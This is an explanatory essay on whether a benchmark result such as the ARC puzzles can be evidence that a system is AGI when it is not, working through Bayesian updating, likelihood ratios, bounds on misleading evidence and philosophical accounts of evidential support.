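# Whether there can be evidence that a system is AGI when it is not

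## The question and the dispute it came from

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system with roughly the breadth and flexibility of human intelligence. Unlike a chess program, such a system could learn both chess and tax law. Several large AI companies are trying to build AGI, and people disagree about how to recognise it. In much of this dispute, people point to something a system has done and call it evidence that the system is AGI. This raises the question of whether there can be evidence that a system is AGI when it is not, which is a question for philosophy at least as much as for computer science.

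The question in this form comes from a June 2024 discussion on Hacker News, an internet forum popular with programmers, where participants were arguing about a contest. ARC Prize (2024) had just offered more than a million dollars to encourage an open-source solution to a set of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet had introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A person needs about thirty seconds to solve one, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026). The best AI score had risen only from 20% in 2019 to 34%. ARC Prize took the gap to mean that the language models of the day memorised patterns and could not reason about new situations, and it described a solution to the puzzles as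 "on the critical path towards AGI".

A set of puzzles like this is a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare AI systems with each other and with humans. A score measures how well a system does on those tasks. Inferring general intelligence from the score is a further step, and the forum participants argued about that step.

### The exchange

One commenter held that solving the puzzles would be evidence of AGI. Others objected that computers had already beaten the best human players at chess and poker, and that nobody considers those programs generally intelligent. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could do nothing else of note. The objectors thought that if every feat that once required a human counts as evidence of AGI, then anything is evidence of anything.

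The commenter replied that the strength of such a success as evidence depends on how likely AGI was to begin with and how easy the problem is to solve by any means. Chess had turned out to be very solvable, so a win at chess is extremely weak evidence. Most attempts at the ARC puzzles had so far failed, so solving them would be stronger evidence. The commenter added that the two sides agreed about chess.

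The other side rejected this, arguing that in ordinary speech "A is evidence of B" means that A is strong evidence of B, and that the commenter had saved a false claim by broadening the word "evidence" until it meant nothing. On this view, nobody would say that rain is evidence of aliens and expect the listener to understand "extremely weak evidence".

The commenter then suggested that the dispute might be about the nature of evidence. The commenter wrote that there can be evidence that something is AGI even if it is not, whereas the other side seemed to assume that any evidence would settle the matter. The other side denied this and argued instead that there might be an undiscovered way of solving the puzzles that no one would call AGI. The definition of AGI may be fuzzy, but if ten lines of ordinary code could solve the puzzles, few people would call that code a general intelligence.

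A defender of the evidence claim then used two cases to try to say when that worry should count. In the first, only humans have ever solved some problem, and nobody has spent any time looking for another way to solve it. If a machine then solves it, we learn little about the machine. In the second, people have spent hundreds of thousands of hours looking for a simple method and have found none. If a machine then solves the problem, we have some reason to think it works as a general intelligence would, whatever the problem is. The argument is decent, but the defender admitted that nobody knows how many possible methods there are, so a calculation along these lines may reflect the starting assumptions of the person doing it more than the world.

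### Hypotheses, probabilities and updates

The commenter relied on a way of thinking about belief that is standard in parts of philosophy and statistics but less familiar elsewhere. It uses only a few concepts.

A hypothesis is a statement that may be true or false and that someone wants to check against what they can observe. The hypothesis here is "this system is AGI". Probability here measures how confident a person is in a hypothesis, from 0 (certain it is false) to 1 (certain it is true). An update is the change in that probability when the person learns something new.

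The main example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* is the solar eclipse of 29 May 1919. Einstein's theory of general relativity implied that the Sun bends passing light. Arthur Eddington's two expeditions observed the bending during the eclipse. The result surprised physicists, who took it as significant support for the theory. Intuitively, they were right to become more confident in the theory, and much more confident because they had not expected the result.

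Philosophers who think of belief this way call themselves Bayesians, after Thomas Bayes, whose theorem gives the arithmetic. They divide their confidence among the possibilities so that the shares add up to 1. To update on an observation, they drop every possibility it rules out, then scale up the remaining shares by the same factor so that they add up to 1 again. If they thought one surviving possibility twice as likely as another before the observation, they still do afterwards.

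For the puzzles, the list has four lines: the system is AGI and passes, it is AGI and fails, it is not AGI and passes, or it is not AGI and fails. A pass rules out the two lines on which the system fails. The new probability that the system is AGI then depends entirely on how probable the two remaining lines were before anyone ran the test.

The eclipse was a simpler case because Einstein's theory could not be true without the light bending, so one of the four lines was empty from the start. For AGI, no line can be ruled out from the start, because a general intelligence might conceivably do badly on coloured grids through some quirk of the format, and a narrow program might do well on them. The rule also does not set the starting shares, which Bayesians call the prior. Two people with different priors can read the same score, update correctly, and reach quite different probabilities. The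 forum participant who worried about starting assumptions had noticed this.

### Three disagreements

With this in hand it is easier to see that the forum participants were having three arguments at once.

The two sides disagreed about the word "evidence". Deep Blue is the clearest example, because there they agreed about nearly everything else. Both thought that we learn next to nothing about a system's general intelligence from its winning at chess. One side called a win extremely weak evidence and the other called it no evidence, and no experiment could settle that difference.

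The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006) describes both usages. The commenter's idea is that evidence for a hypothesis is whatever makes it more likely to be true. The other idea, which seems older, is that evidence is a reliable sign, as smoke is of fire or Koplik spots are of measles. The objectors were closer to this second idea. A win at chess may slightly raise the probability that a machine has general intelligence, but it is a very unreliable sign, since machines without general intelligence keep winning at chess.

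They also disagreed about "AGI". One participant thought that language models with access to software tools were already general enough to count as AGI, and that critics were now collecting the odd cases in which they fail. Another thought the same models were closer to Deep Blue than to anything intelligent, because they lacked a working memory and could not back up after a failure, learn from it and try again. The two could have agreed on every recorded success and failure and still disagreed about whether to call the models AGI.

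Definitions of AGI differ. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that did most paid work well, but only after far more practice than any person needs, would meet OpenAI's definition but not ARC Prize's.

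If the participants had agreed on what both words meant, they would still have had to estimate how likely a system without general intelligence is to pass, which is the size of the line "not AGI and passes". This is a question about the world, and it was the most substantial part of the exchange.

One sceptic described two ways in which a narrow system might pass the test. A programmer could write down the techniques that the puzzles seem to call for and have a computer try them in every combination. Or someone could generate a huge number of similar puzzles and train a language model on them, so that it would solve the real ones by recall. A version of the first method had already been tried. Henry and colleagues report that the winner of a 2020 contest on the puzzles reached about 20% by brute-force search through possible programs. In 2024, nobody knew whether such a method could get from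 20% to nearly everything.

The defenders could point to all the failed attempts, but how much those failures support their view depends on how thorough the search was. One participant, invoking the old saying about absence of evidence, said that not finding something does suggest it isn't there, provided you have looked in most of the places it could be.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on evidence gives a historical parallel. Before Darwin, the close fit between living things and their surroundings seemed to support the hypothesis that an intelligent creator had designed them. Darwin's theory offered another explanation for it, which weakened the support for design even though the facts about the organisms had not changed. Similarly, a puzzle score becomes weaker evidence of AGI when somebody describes a plausible narrow method that would produce it. The sceptics on the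 forum went further and wanted to discount the score for methods that nobody had yet described. That is reasonable up to a point, but taken far enough it would discount any result.

The same sceptic concluded that how a system solves the puzzles matters more than whether it solves them. A score alone is a poor guide to how a system solves them. ARC Prize itself complains in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* that benchmarks "usually only tell you if a model passed or failed". Another suggestion on the forum was to test for generality with a very broad collection of human-level tasks, or to work out what human intelligence consists of and test for each ingredient, alone and in combination. In either case, some of the problems would have to be new to the system, and not just rearranged versions of what it saw in training.

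The three disagreements are independent, so two people can agree that a high score is evidence of AGI without noticing that they mean different things. Someone who counts any support as evidence, sets a high bar for AGI and thinks that narrow systems often pass the test would see the score as weak evidence for a claim that is probably false. Someone who reserves the word "evidence" for strong support but thinks that narrow systems almost never pass may also call the score evidence, and would be making a much stronger claim.

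### Evidence, proof and what is so

Part of the confusion on the forum came from switching between "there is evidence that the system is AGI", "there is proof that the system is AGI" and "the system is AGI". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, evidence makes a hypothesis more likely, and conclusive proof is the extreme case in which evidence establishes it, though philosophers dispute whether this ever fully happens. The third claim is about the system itself, so if the word "AGI" is clear enough, the claim is true or false regardless of what anyone has shown.

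The encyclopedia quotes an example from the philosopher J. L. Austin. Pig-like tracks outside a farm building are some evidence that there is a pig inside. A few buckets of pig-food are a bit more evidence, and the noises and smell may be better still. But once the animal walks out and stands in front of you, Austin thought, you can see that it is a pig and are no longer collecting evidence that it is one.

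Evidence of the tracks-and-buckets kind can also mislead people. A lawyer may argue, sometimes correctly, that a corrupt officer planted the bloodied knife. Philosophers call this misleading evidence, and many hold that a person who follows it to a false belief has made no error of reasoning. The forum participants were disputing, in part, whether "evidence" is the right word for such cases.

With AGI, it is hard to say what would correspond to the pig walking out. People can watch a system work for months and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because they define AGI differently or suspect that the system's performance comes from something narrow. This difficulty has persisted since the forum discussion. Several models now score 98.5% on the 2024 puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, and in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score on a much harder successor.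 ARC Prize called that result "meaningful progress" towards generalization, repeated that it had never meant such a score to be "proof of achieving AGI", and added that it was not claiming the model is AGI. These three statements are consistent, but they leave open whether the score is evidence of AGI.

Others were less careful that month. On 3 September, the day OpenAI released Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "I think we're there", but left readers to decide for themselves whether the model qualified (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. He had already said so in March, citing the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes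 his commercial interest in the claim. Neither man gave a test that the system had to pass for the claim to be true. Anyone checking these claims must first decide what would count as evidence for them, and how much of that evidence a system that is not AGI could be expected to produce.

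## The view that evidence is anything that raises the probability

The forum commenter's claim that there can be evidence that something is AGI even if it is not relies on a definition of evidence. Under this definition, an observation is evidence for a hypothesis if it makes the hypothesis more probable, even slightly. Philosophers call this incremental support. Many people who forecast AI progress know the idea from the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and reasoning. In *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2007), he describes how an observation shifts probability from hypotheses that made it less likely to those that made it more likely. A hypothesis can gain probability this way even if it is false.

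If that is what evidence is, the commenter was right, and the proof is short.

### Bayes' theorem in odds form

The proof is easiest in odds. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Let H be the hypothesis that the system is AGI, and let E be an observation, such as a pass on some test. P(H) is the probability of H before the observation, P(H | E) is its probability afterwards, and P(E | H) is the probability of the observation if H is true.

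Once E has happened, the probability of H is the share of E's probability that falls on H:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

The same goes for the hypothesis that the system is not AGI:

P(not-H | E) = P(not-H) × P(E | not-H) / P(E)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(E):

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = P(H) / P(not-H) × P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)

In the odds form of Bayes' theorem, the odds of a hypothesis after an observation equal the odds before it, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. That ratio is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

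Suppose that an AGI would pass the test with probability a, that any other system would pass with probability b, and that a is larger than b. A pass then multiplies the odds that the system is AGI by the likelihood ratio a/b, which is more than 1. This raises the probability of AGI unless it was already exactly 0 or 1, so by the definition above, a pass is evidence of AGI. If b is more than zero, a system that is not AGI can pass, and when it does, there is evidence that it is AGI.

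The definition avoids this conclusion only if b is zero, in which case nothing short of AGI could pass the test and a pass would be proof. Any weaker test can be expected to produce evidence for a false hypothesis from time to time. The observer cannot see which kind of system is taking the test, so must do the same calculation in either case.

### An invented test

The numbers in the following example are fictitious and describe no real test or system. A person gives a probability of 10% to the hypothesis that a certain system is AGI. There is a test that an AGI would pass 95% of the time and that a system that is not AGI would pass 30% of the time. It helps to picture 1,000 systems about which the person knows equally little:

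| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Not AGI | 270 | 630 | 900 |
| Total | 365 | 635 | 1,000 |

If the system passes, it is one of the 365 in the first column, of which 95 are AGI, so the probability that it is AGI rises to 26%. If it fails, it is one of 635, of which 5 are AGI, so the probability drops to 0.8%. The odds form gives the same answers. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 95/30, or about 3.17, which changes the prior odds of 1 to 9 to about 1 to 2.8. A fail has a likelihood ratio of 5/70, or 1/14, which changes the prior odds to 1 to 126.

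On this view, the pass is evidence that the system is AGI, since it raises the probability from 10% to 26%. But 270 of the 365 passes, or 74%, come from systems that are not AGI. There are nine times as many of these systems as AGIs, so the 30% of them that pass outnumber the 95% of AGIs that pass. Philosophers who ask for absolute support, meaning that the hypothesis must end up probable, would therefore not call this pass evidence.

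The result depends heavily on the assumption that 30% of the systems that are not AGI could pass. If only 3% could, a pass would raise the probability of AGI to 78%. The two sides on the forum were in effect arguing about this percentage. Finding it for a real test is a separate and harder problem.

### If a pass counts for, a fail counts against

Before the test, the person expects a pass with probability 36.5% and a fail with probability 63.5%. A pass would raise their probability that the system is AGI to 26.0%, and a fail would lower it to 0.8%. The average of these two figures, weighted by the probability of each result, is 0.365 × 26.0% + 0.635 × 0.8%, or 10%, which is the probability they started with.

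This is no accident of the numbers. The system is AGI and passes, or it is AGI and fails, so the probability of AGI is the sum of the two:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not-E) × P(H | not-E)

The right-hand side is the average of the two later probabilities, weighted by how likely each result is. Yudkowsky calls this conservation of expected evidence. LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* notes that probability textbooks call it the law of total expectation or the law of iterated expectations. So nobody can plan a test that they expect, on average, to make them more confident, because if they did expect that, they ought to be more confident already.

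The current probability of AGI is an average of its probabilities after a pass and after a fail, weighted by how likely each result is. So if a pass would raise the probability, a fail must lower it. The two changes need not be the same size, and the more likely result produces the smaller change. Here a pass raises the probability by 16 percentage points, while a fail, which is more likely, lowers it by 9.

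Yudkowsky's example of someone breaking this rule is Earl Warren, later Chief Justice, who testified at a congressional hearing in San Francisco in February 1942, shortly before the government interned Japanese Americans. When a questioner pointed out that Japanese Americans had committed no sabotage, Warren replied that this was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", because it suggested that saboteurs were waiting to strike all at once. Yudkowsky grants that an organised group of saboteurs might wait. But an absence of sabotage is still more likely if no such group exists, so it is evidence against such a group.

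A reader's comment under the essay offers Warren a defence. Suppose that disaffected people acting alone would commit small acts of sabotage, while an organised group would hold back for one large attack. Small acts would then be weak evidence against a group, a large attack would be strong evidence for one, and complete quiet might be weak evidence for one. This is coherent because, with more than two possible results, the rule fixes only the average over all of them, so any single result can count for or against a group. But the reader doubts that Warren would have seen a few small acts of sabotage as good news, and wishes someone at the hearing had asked him what he would accept as evidence that there was no organised group.

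That question is just as useful for AGI, where it can reveal mistakes by both enthusiasts and sceptics. If an AGI would often fail because of an awkward format, then a is lower and a high score is weaker evidence. An enthusiast who celebrates high scores but blames every low score on the format may have overlooked this. If a fail lowers the probability that a system is AGI, a pass must raise it, so it cannot be literally true that a fail shows a system is not AGI and a pass shows nothing, as a sceptic may say.

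The sceptic can consistently hold a slightly weaker view, that failing a test is strong evidence against AGI and passing it is very weak evidence for AGI. Suppose that an AGI would pass some easy test 99% of the time and that other systems would pass it 90% of the time. If the probability of AGI starts at 10%, a pass raises it to 10.9% and a fail lowers it to 1.1%. The sceptic can think of the ARC puzzles in this way, but must still count a success as some evidence of AGI.

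### When the system is not AGI

A person who does not know whether the system is AGI should expect their probability after the test to average 10%. Someone who does know can calculate a different average for that person. If the system is not AGI, it passes 30% of the time, which raises the person's probability to 26%, and fails 70% of the time, which lowers it to 0.8%. The average is then 8.4%, slightly below the initial 10%. If the system is AGI, the average is 24.8%.

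If a test has two results, the person's average probability of AGI after the test is higher when the system is AGI than when it is not, because an AGI passes more often and a pass leaves the person more confident of AGI than a fail does. The two averages, weighted at 10% and 90%, must come out at the original 10%, so the first is above 10% and the second is below it. Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, prove a more general result for any finite number of hypotheses and test results. The average probability of the true hypothesis is never lower after the test than before, and it stays the same only if the test carries no information. They asked a substantial number of colleagues in economics and statistics about the result, and none claimed to have known it, though none was surprised.

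This guarantee does not make misleading results rare. Francetich and Kreps imagine Alice, who is 90% sure that a die is fair. If it is loaded, it comes up five with probability 1/5 instead of 1/6. Suppose the die is loaded and Alice throws it once. Four times out of five she sees another number, and her probability that the die is loaded falls from 10% to 9.6%. One time in five she sees a five, and it rises to 11.8%. The evidence misleads her 80% of the time, but her probability still moves slightly towards the truth on average, to 10.06%, because a five changes it more than another number does.

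In the invented AGI test, by contrast, a system that is not AGI produces the misleading result less often than the accurate one, but the misleading result moves the probability by more percentage points. In both cases the probability moves towards the truth on average, but someone who has only one result may still be misled.

### How often strong evidence misleads

*On the Probability of Observing Misleading Statistical Evidence* (2000), by the statistician Richard Royall, examines how likely a test is to produce strong evidence for a false hypothesis. If the hypothesis is false, the probability of getting a likelihood ratio of k or more in its favour is at most 1/k.

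This follows from adding up the probabilities of all the possible test results that have a likelihood ratio of at least k. Each of these results is, by definition, at least k times as probable if the hypothesis is true as it is if the hypothesis is false, so the same holds for their total probability. Their total probability if the hypothesis is true cannot be more than 1, so their total probability if it is false cannot be more than 1/k.

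Royall uses ratios of 8 and 32 as benchmarks for fairly strong and strong evidence. The probability that a false hypothesis gets a ratio of 8 or more is at most 12.5%, and for a ratio of 32 or more it is at most about 3.1%. This result is older than Royall's work. I. J. Good's *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors*, published in 1965 in a technical journal of the US National Security Agency, lists it without proof, and Good recalls first hearing of it in 1949.

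Turing showed that if a hypothesis is false, the average likelihood ratio in its favour is exactly 1, which helps explain the bound. In the running example, a system that is not AGI gets a ratio of 3.17 with probability 30% and a ratio of 1/14 with probability 70%, and 0.30 × 3.17 + 0.70 × 1/14 comes to 1. Ratios cannot be negative, so if they average 1, they can reach 32 at most one time in 32.

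A single pass on the invented test has a ratio of only 3.17. The bound is then 31.6%, and the true figure is 30%. To get strong evidence, the person needs more tests. As Good notes, likelihood ratios multiply when the results are independent of each other both if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. If the person had several tests like the first one, and they were independent in this sense, a run of passes would have these effects:

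| Passes in a row | Likelihood ratio | Probability of AGI | Chance of this run if not AGI | Upper bound (1/k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 26% | 30% | 31.6% |
| 2 | 10.0 | 53% | 9% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 31.8 | 78% | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 100.6 | 92% | 0.8% | 1.0% |

Independence is a strong assumption. A program that solves one set of puzzles by some narrow method will probably solve a similar set the same way, so the second success adds much less evidence than it does in the table.

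Francetich and Kreps show that the chance of misleading results is also limited when a tester runs test after test and stops as soon as the results look impressive. The probability that the true hypothesis is below a given level when the tester stops is at most the logarithm of its starting probability divided by the logarithm of that level. In the running example, "not AGI" starts at 90%. If the system is not AGI, a tester who can stop at any time has at most a 3.5% chance of getting that hypothesis below 5%. Turing's average gives a tighter limit. Raising the probability of AGI from 10% to 95% requires a combined likelihood ratio of 171, and the chance of reaching that ratio when the system is not AGI is at most 1 in 171, or about 0.6%, whatever stopping rule the tester uses.

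The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2012) applies the same inequality to an infinite series of experiments by treating the series as one large experiment. If the experiments become less and less informative, the person may never become certain of the truth. But as long as the person has the likelihoods right, no series is guaranteed to make them certain of something false.

### What these guarantees assume

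Pruss's proviso applies to everything in this part of the argument. The person in the running example believes that 30% of systems that are not AGI would pass. Suppose the true figure is 80%, perhaps because the test questions were in the training data. A pass still raises the person's probability of AGI to 26%, so when the system is not AGI, their average probability after the test is 21%, about double what it was before. The evidence therefore misleads them on average. They also believe that a false pass can happen at most 31.6% of the time, when the actual rate is 80%.

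A system that is not AGI will, on average, push the person's opinion the wrong way if its false-pass rate is above 36.5%, which is how often the person expected an unknown system to pass. Someone else who knew about the leaked questions could predict this. *Weight of Evidence*, Good's survey of the subject, makes the general point that new evidence always helps on average by a person's own estimate, but may not by someone else's.

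A related problem can arise even if the 30% is correct, because it is an average over many kinds of system that are not AGI. Suppose that a quarter of these systems are very good at such tests and pass 90% of the time, while the rest pass 10% of the time. The overall rate is still 30%, and the average probability of AGI after testing a system that is not AGI is still 8.4%. But the average is 23.5% for the skilled test-takers and 3.3% for the others. If companies mostly submit skilled test-takers, the evidence will regularly mislead the people who read the results, even though they have made no mistake about systems in general. This is close to what the sceptics on the forum feared, and the theorems do not rule it out.

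The bound also requires someone to specify the hypothesis before seeing the result. Royall illustrates this with a shuffled deck of cards whose top card turns out to be the ace of diamonds. A normal deck would give this result with probability 1/52, and a trick deck of 52 aces of diamonds would be certain to give it. The likelihood ratio is 52 in favour of the trick deck, well above Royall's benchmark of 32. If somebody had named that trick deck beforehand, a normal deck would produce such strong misleading evidence only one time in 52. But whatever card comes up, somebody can afterwards propose a deck of 52 copies of it, so a normal deck would always provide strong evidence that it is not normal.

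Royall replied that this objection confuses evidence with belief. In his view, the ace is strong evidence for the trick deck over the normal one, and we remain unconvinced only because we thought such a deck so unlikely to begin with. In *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014), the philosopher Deborah Mayo still treats the case as a reason to reject the likelihood ratio as an account of evidence, arguing that a hypothesis made to fit the data will always look well supported. Mayo instead requires severe tests, which a hypothesis would very probably have failed if it were false.

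Someone who defines evidence as whatever raises the probability of a hypothesis has a better reply than Royall's. Good's list also includes the result that the likelihood ratio for a compound hypothesis is the weighted average of the ratios for its parts. There are 52 possible trick decks of this kind. If they are equally likely, the ace of diamonds has a ratio of 52 for one of them and 0 for each of the other 51, which averages to 1. So the card is no evidence that the deck is a trick deck, and only shows which trick deck it would be if it were one. The support looked strong because whoever made up the hypothesis after seeing the card had forgotten the other 51 trick decks, which the card ruled out.

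People can make the same mistake with AGI. If someone studies a system's record and then chooses a notion of general intelligence to match it, the record will fit that notion very well, but the fit will be little evidence that the system is AGI. The same is true of a good test result if a company ran many tests and announced only the best one.

### Whether everything becomes evidence

On this definition, rain is evidence of aliens only if it is more likely to rain with aliens than without them. As far as anyone knows, it is not, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and rain is not even extremely weak evidence of aliens. The definition therefore does not have the consequence that the objectors on the forum feared, that anything would be evidence of anything. If somebody did have a theory on which aliens cause rain, a dry day would have to count against aliens, because by conservation of expected evidence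 the possible observations cannot all support the same hypothesis.

Under this definition, an impressive feat may not even count in favour of AGI. Almost every human would lose a chess match against Garry Kasparov, and a machine with roughly human breadth and ability might well lose too. Among machines entered in a match with the world champion, those built only for chess may be more likely to win. If so, Deep Blue's victory was slight evidence against its general intelligence, and both sides on the forum had misjudged how much to concede.

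Still, the objectors have a point, because so many things are faintly connected that likelihood ratios of exactly 1 are probably uncommon. In a standard example from logic, "all crows are black" is equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a crow", and a purple sweet is neither black nor a crow. Under some assumptions about how someone came across the sweet, it very slightly raises the probability that all crows are black. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay used purple sweets to object to the definition, adding that they support the claim that all crows are white just as well.

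The usual reply is that evidence comes in amounts. LessWrong's *Amount of Evidence* says, "To a Bayesian, evidence is a quantitative concept", and adds that the more improbable a hypothesis is at the outset, the more evidence it takes to make it worth considering. On this view, asking only whether a fact is evidence for AGI is uninformative because nearly every fact is, but people can still tell weak evidence from strong.

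Good gave this quantity the name "weight of evidence", an old phrase to which Good's survey attaches a precise meaning: the logarithm of the factor by which an observation multiplies the odds. In the simple cases considered here, that factor is the likelihood ratio. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so

log of the prior odds + weight of evidence = log of the posterior odds

Good compared this to the scales of the goddess of justice, with evidence for a hypothesis in one pan and evidence against it in the other.

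Turing had used the same quantity in 1941 at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, to keep a running score for guesses about enemy messages. Good remarked that this was essentially an application of Bayes' theorem, and Turing answered "I suppose so". The codebreakers recorded their scores on sheets printed in the town of Banbury, so Turing called the unit a ban. One ban multiplies the odds by ten. A deciban, which is a tenth of a ban, multiplies them by about 5/4. Good thought this was about the smallest weight of evidence a person can perceive.

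In the running example, the person starts at odds of 1 to 9, or −9.5 decibans. A pass adds 5.0 decibans, which brings them to −4.5, and a second independent pass would bring them to 0.5, just past even odds. A fail subtracts 11.5 decibans, so it counts more than twice as much as a pass. By comparison, suppose some everyday fact is 1.0001 times as likely if there are aliens as if there are none. About 2,300 independent facts of this kind would add up to one deciban, and a person who started at odds of a million to one against aliens would need 60 decibans to reach even odds.

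Good argued against instead measuring strength by the number of percentage points by which the probability rises. Going from 50% to 75% takes evidence that triples the odds, while going from 75% to 100%, also a rise of 25 points, takes proof. The number of points also depends on a person's starting probability. The same pass takes one person from 1% to 3%, another from 10% to 26%, and a third from 50% to 76%. All three should agree that the pass is worth 5 decibans, as long as they agree on how often each kind of system passes. Good thought that the weight should depend only on those pass rates, just as a jury weighing a piece of evidence should consider only how probable it would be if the accused were guilty and how probable if the accused were innocent.

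On this scale, too, evidence favours the truth on average. Turing proved that the expected weight of evidence is positive for a true hypothesis and negative for a false one, unless the test is irrelevant. On the invented test, the expected weight of evidence for AGI is 4.2 decibans if the system is AGI and −6.5 if it is not. Individual results can fall far from such averages. Good works out a case in which the weight of evidence for the truth follows a bell curve with an average of 16 decibans, a likelihood ratio of 40. About one time in six, the result is below 4 decibans, a ratio of about 2.5. One time in 740, the evidence favours the false hypothesis by a factor of more than 100. That is well below the maximum frequency set by Royall's bound, which is one time in 100.

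None of this settles what "evidence" means in ordinary English. Another comment under Yudkowsky's essay makes the objectors' case better than they do. In conversation, people mention only what they think is worth mentioning, and the philosopher Paul Grice made this into a theory of how listeners work out what a speaker means. So if somebody says that there is evidence of aliens, listeners assume that it is strong enough to be worth their attention. The comment concludes that the mathematical notion is a separate concept that shares a name with the everyday one, and that people who use it should not correct everybody else.

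Grice's theory can also help defenders of the definition, because it separates what a sentence means from what a listener may fairly conclude when someone says it. "There is evidence that this system is AGI" could be true after one pass on the invented test but still misleading to announce. A defender can accept that and recommend saying how strong the evidence is. "The system passed a test that an AGI is about three times as likely to pass as other systems are" is just as easy to follow, and nobody would mistake it for a claim that AGI has arrived.

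## The view that weak or misleading support is not evidence

The forum participants who refused to call a win at chess evidence of AGI thought that a small rise in probability is not enough to count as evidence. They did not dispute Bayes' theorem. Several philosophers agree with them, for different reasons, but only some of those reasons rule out evidence for a false hypothesis.

### Firmer and firm

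Philosophers cannot define "evidence" however they like. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, lawyers, historians, journalists and ordinary people often use the word too. When these people say there is evidence of something, they usually convey that the support is fairly strong. For example, a patient whose doctor reports evidence of a tumour will not assume that the chance of having one has only risen from one in a million to two in a million.

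Rudolf Carnap, who worked on the logic of probability, distinguished in 1962 between how probable a hypothesis is on the evidence, which he called its firmness, and how much new evidence raises that probability (quoted in Logins, *Is an increase in probability always an increase in evidential support?*). Evidence gives a hypothesis incremental support when it raises the hypothesis's probability. A hypothesis has absolute support when its probability ends up above some threshold, normally at least one half. Evidence can therefore give a hypothesis incremental support without giving it absolute support.

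Logins illustrates this with a home pregnancy test. A negative result makes it less likely that a woman is pregnant, but if such tests miss many pregnancies, she would need a blood test to be sure. The negative result gives "not pregnant" incremental support but not absolute support. Similarly, a pass on the invented AGI test raises the probability of AGI, but only from 10% to 26%.

Reserving the word "evidence" for absolute support means that one pass is not evidence of AGI, but it still allows evidence for false hypotheses. Two independent passes raise the probability of AGI to 53%, which is above one half, and 81 of the 900 systems that are not AGI would also get two passes. By this standard, there is evidence that each of those 81 systems is AGI. Raising the threshold reduces their number, but some remain unless the threshold is certainty.

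Absolute support is also a poor definition of evidence on its own. Suppose an enthusiast is 99.9% sure that a system is AGI and then watches it fail the invented test. The enthusiast's confidence should fall to 98.6%. That is still far above one half, so if evidence were whatever leaves a hypothesis probable, the failure would be evidence of AGI. Anyone who wants a high bar must also require the observation to bear on the hypothesis in the right way, and much of the philosophical work is on specifying that way.

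A high bar for what counts as evidence also makes it hard to tell what people mean by "no evidence." The blogger Scott Alexander, in *The Phrase "No Evidence" Is A Red Flag For Bad Science Communication*, compares headlines from the coronavirus pandemic. Early in 2020, officials said that there was "no evidence" that the virus was airborne, because no study had yet proved it. Later headlines said that there was "no evidence" that vaccines cause miscarriage, meaning that the claim was false. Readers who had seen the first kind of statement overturned within weeks had little reason to trust the second kind.

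Alexander doubts that any definition of the phrase "no evidence" could avoid misleading people. According to a tongue-in-cheek medical paper, nobody had run a proper study showing that parachutes help people who jump out of planes. Nobody has investigated whether Henry VIII had a spleen either, though he obviously did. Dozens of peer-reviewed studies favour homeopathy, but Alexander dismisses them because he thinks it is very unlikely to work.

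A follow-up post, *Addendum To "No Evidence" Post*, gives a numerical example. The Financial Times used the phrase "no evidence" when a study failed to show that a new variant of the virus was less lethal. In response to the study, forecasters on the site Metaculus lowered their consensus probability that the variant was less lethal from 72% to 63%. That drop corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 against the claim, so the forecasters treated the study as weak evidence and still thought the claim more likely true than false. The consensus later rose to 80%.

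Saying "There is no evidence that this system is AGI" would be just as confusing if the system had passed the invented test once. Some listeners would conclude that nobody had tested the system, and others that it had failed. This is a good reason to avoid the phrase, but a weaker reason to call every slight rise in probability "evidence", since a speaker can keep that word for strong support and describe weak support differently.

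### A good reason to believe

The philosopher of science Peter Achinstein has argued since "Concepts of Evidence" (1978) that something can raise a hypothesis's probability without being evidence for it. In one of his examples, a champion swimmer gets into a pool. This makes her more likely to drown, since people who stay out of the water do not drown in it, but nobody would call it evidence that she will drown.

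Logins discusses at length a lottery example from *The Book of Evidence* (2001). There are 1,000 tickets, of which John has 100 and Bill has one. Before the draw, someone destroys every ticket except theirs. Bill's chance of winning rises nearly tenfold, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 101. But Achinstein thinks it is much more plausible to call the destruction of the tickets evidence that John won than evidence that Bill won, since John now has a 99% chance.

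Achinstein later derived this verdict from two principles. The first is that evidence for a hypothesis is a good reason to believe it. The second is that a good reason to believe one hypothesis cannot also be a good reason to believe an incompatible one. So the destruction of the tickets cannot be evidence both that John won and that Bill won. On the probability-raising definition, it is evidence for both, because it raises John's and Bill's chances of having won and lowers everybody else's.

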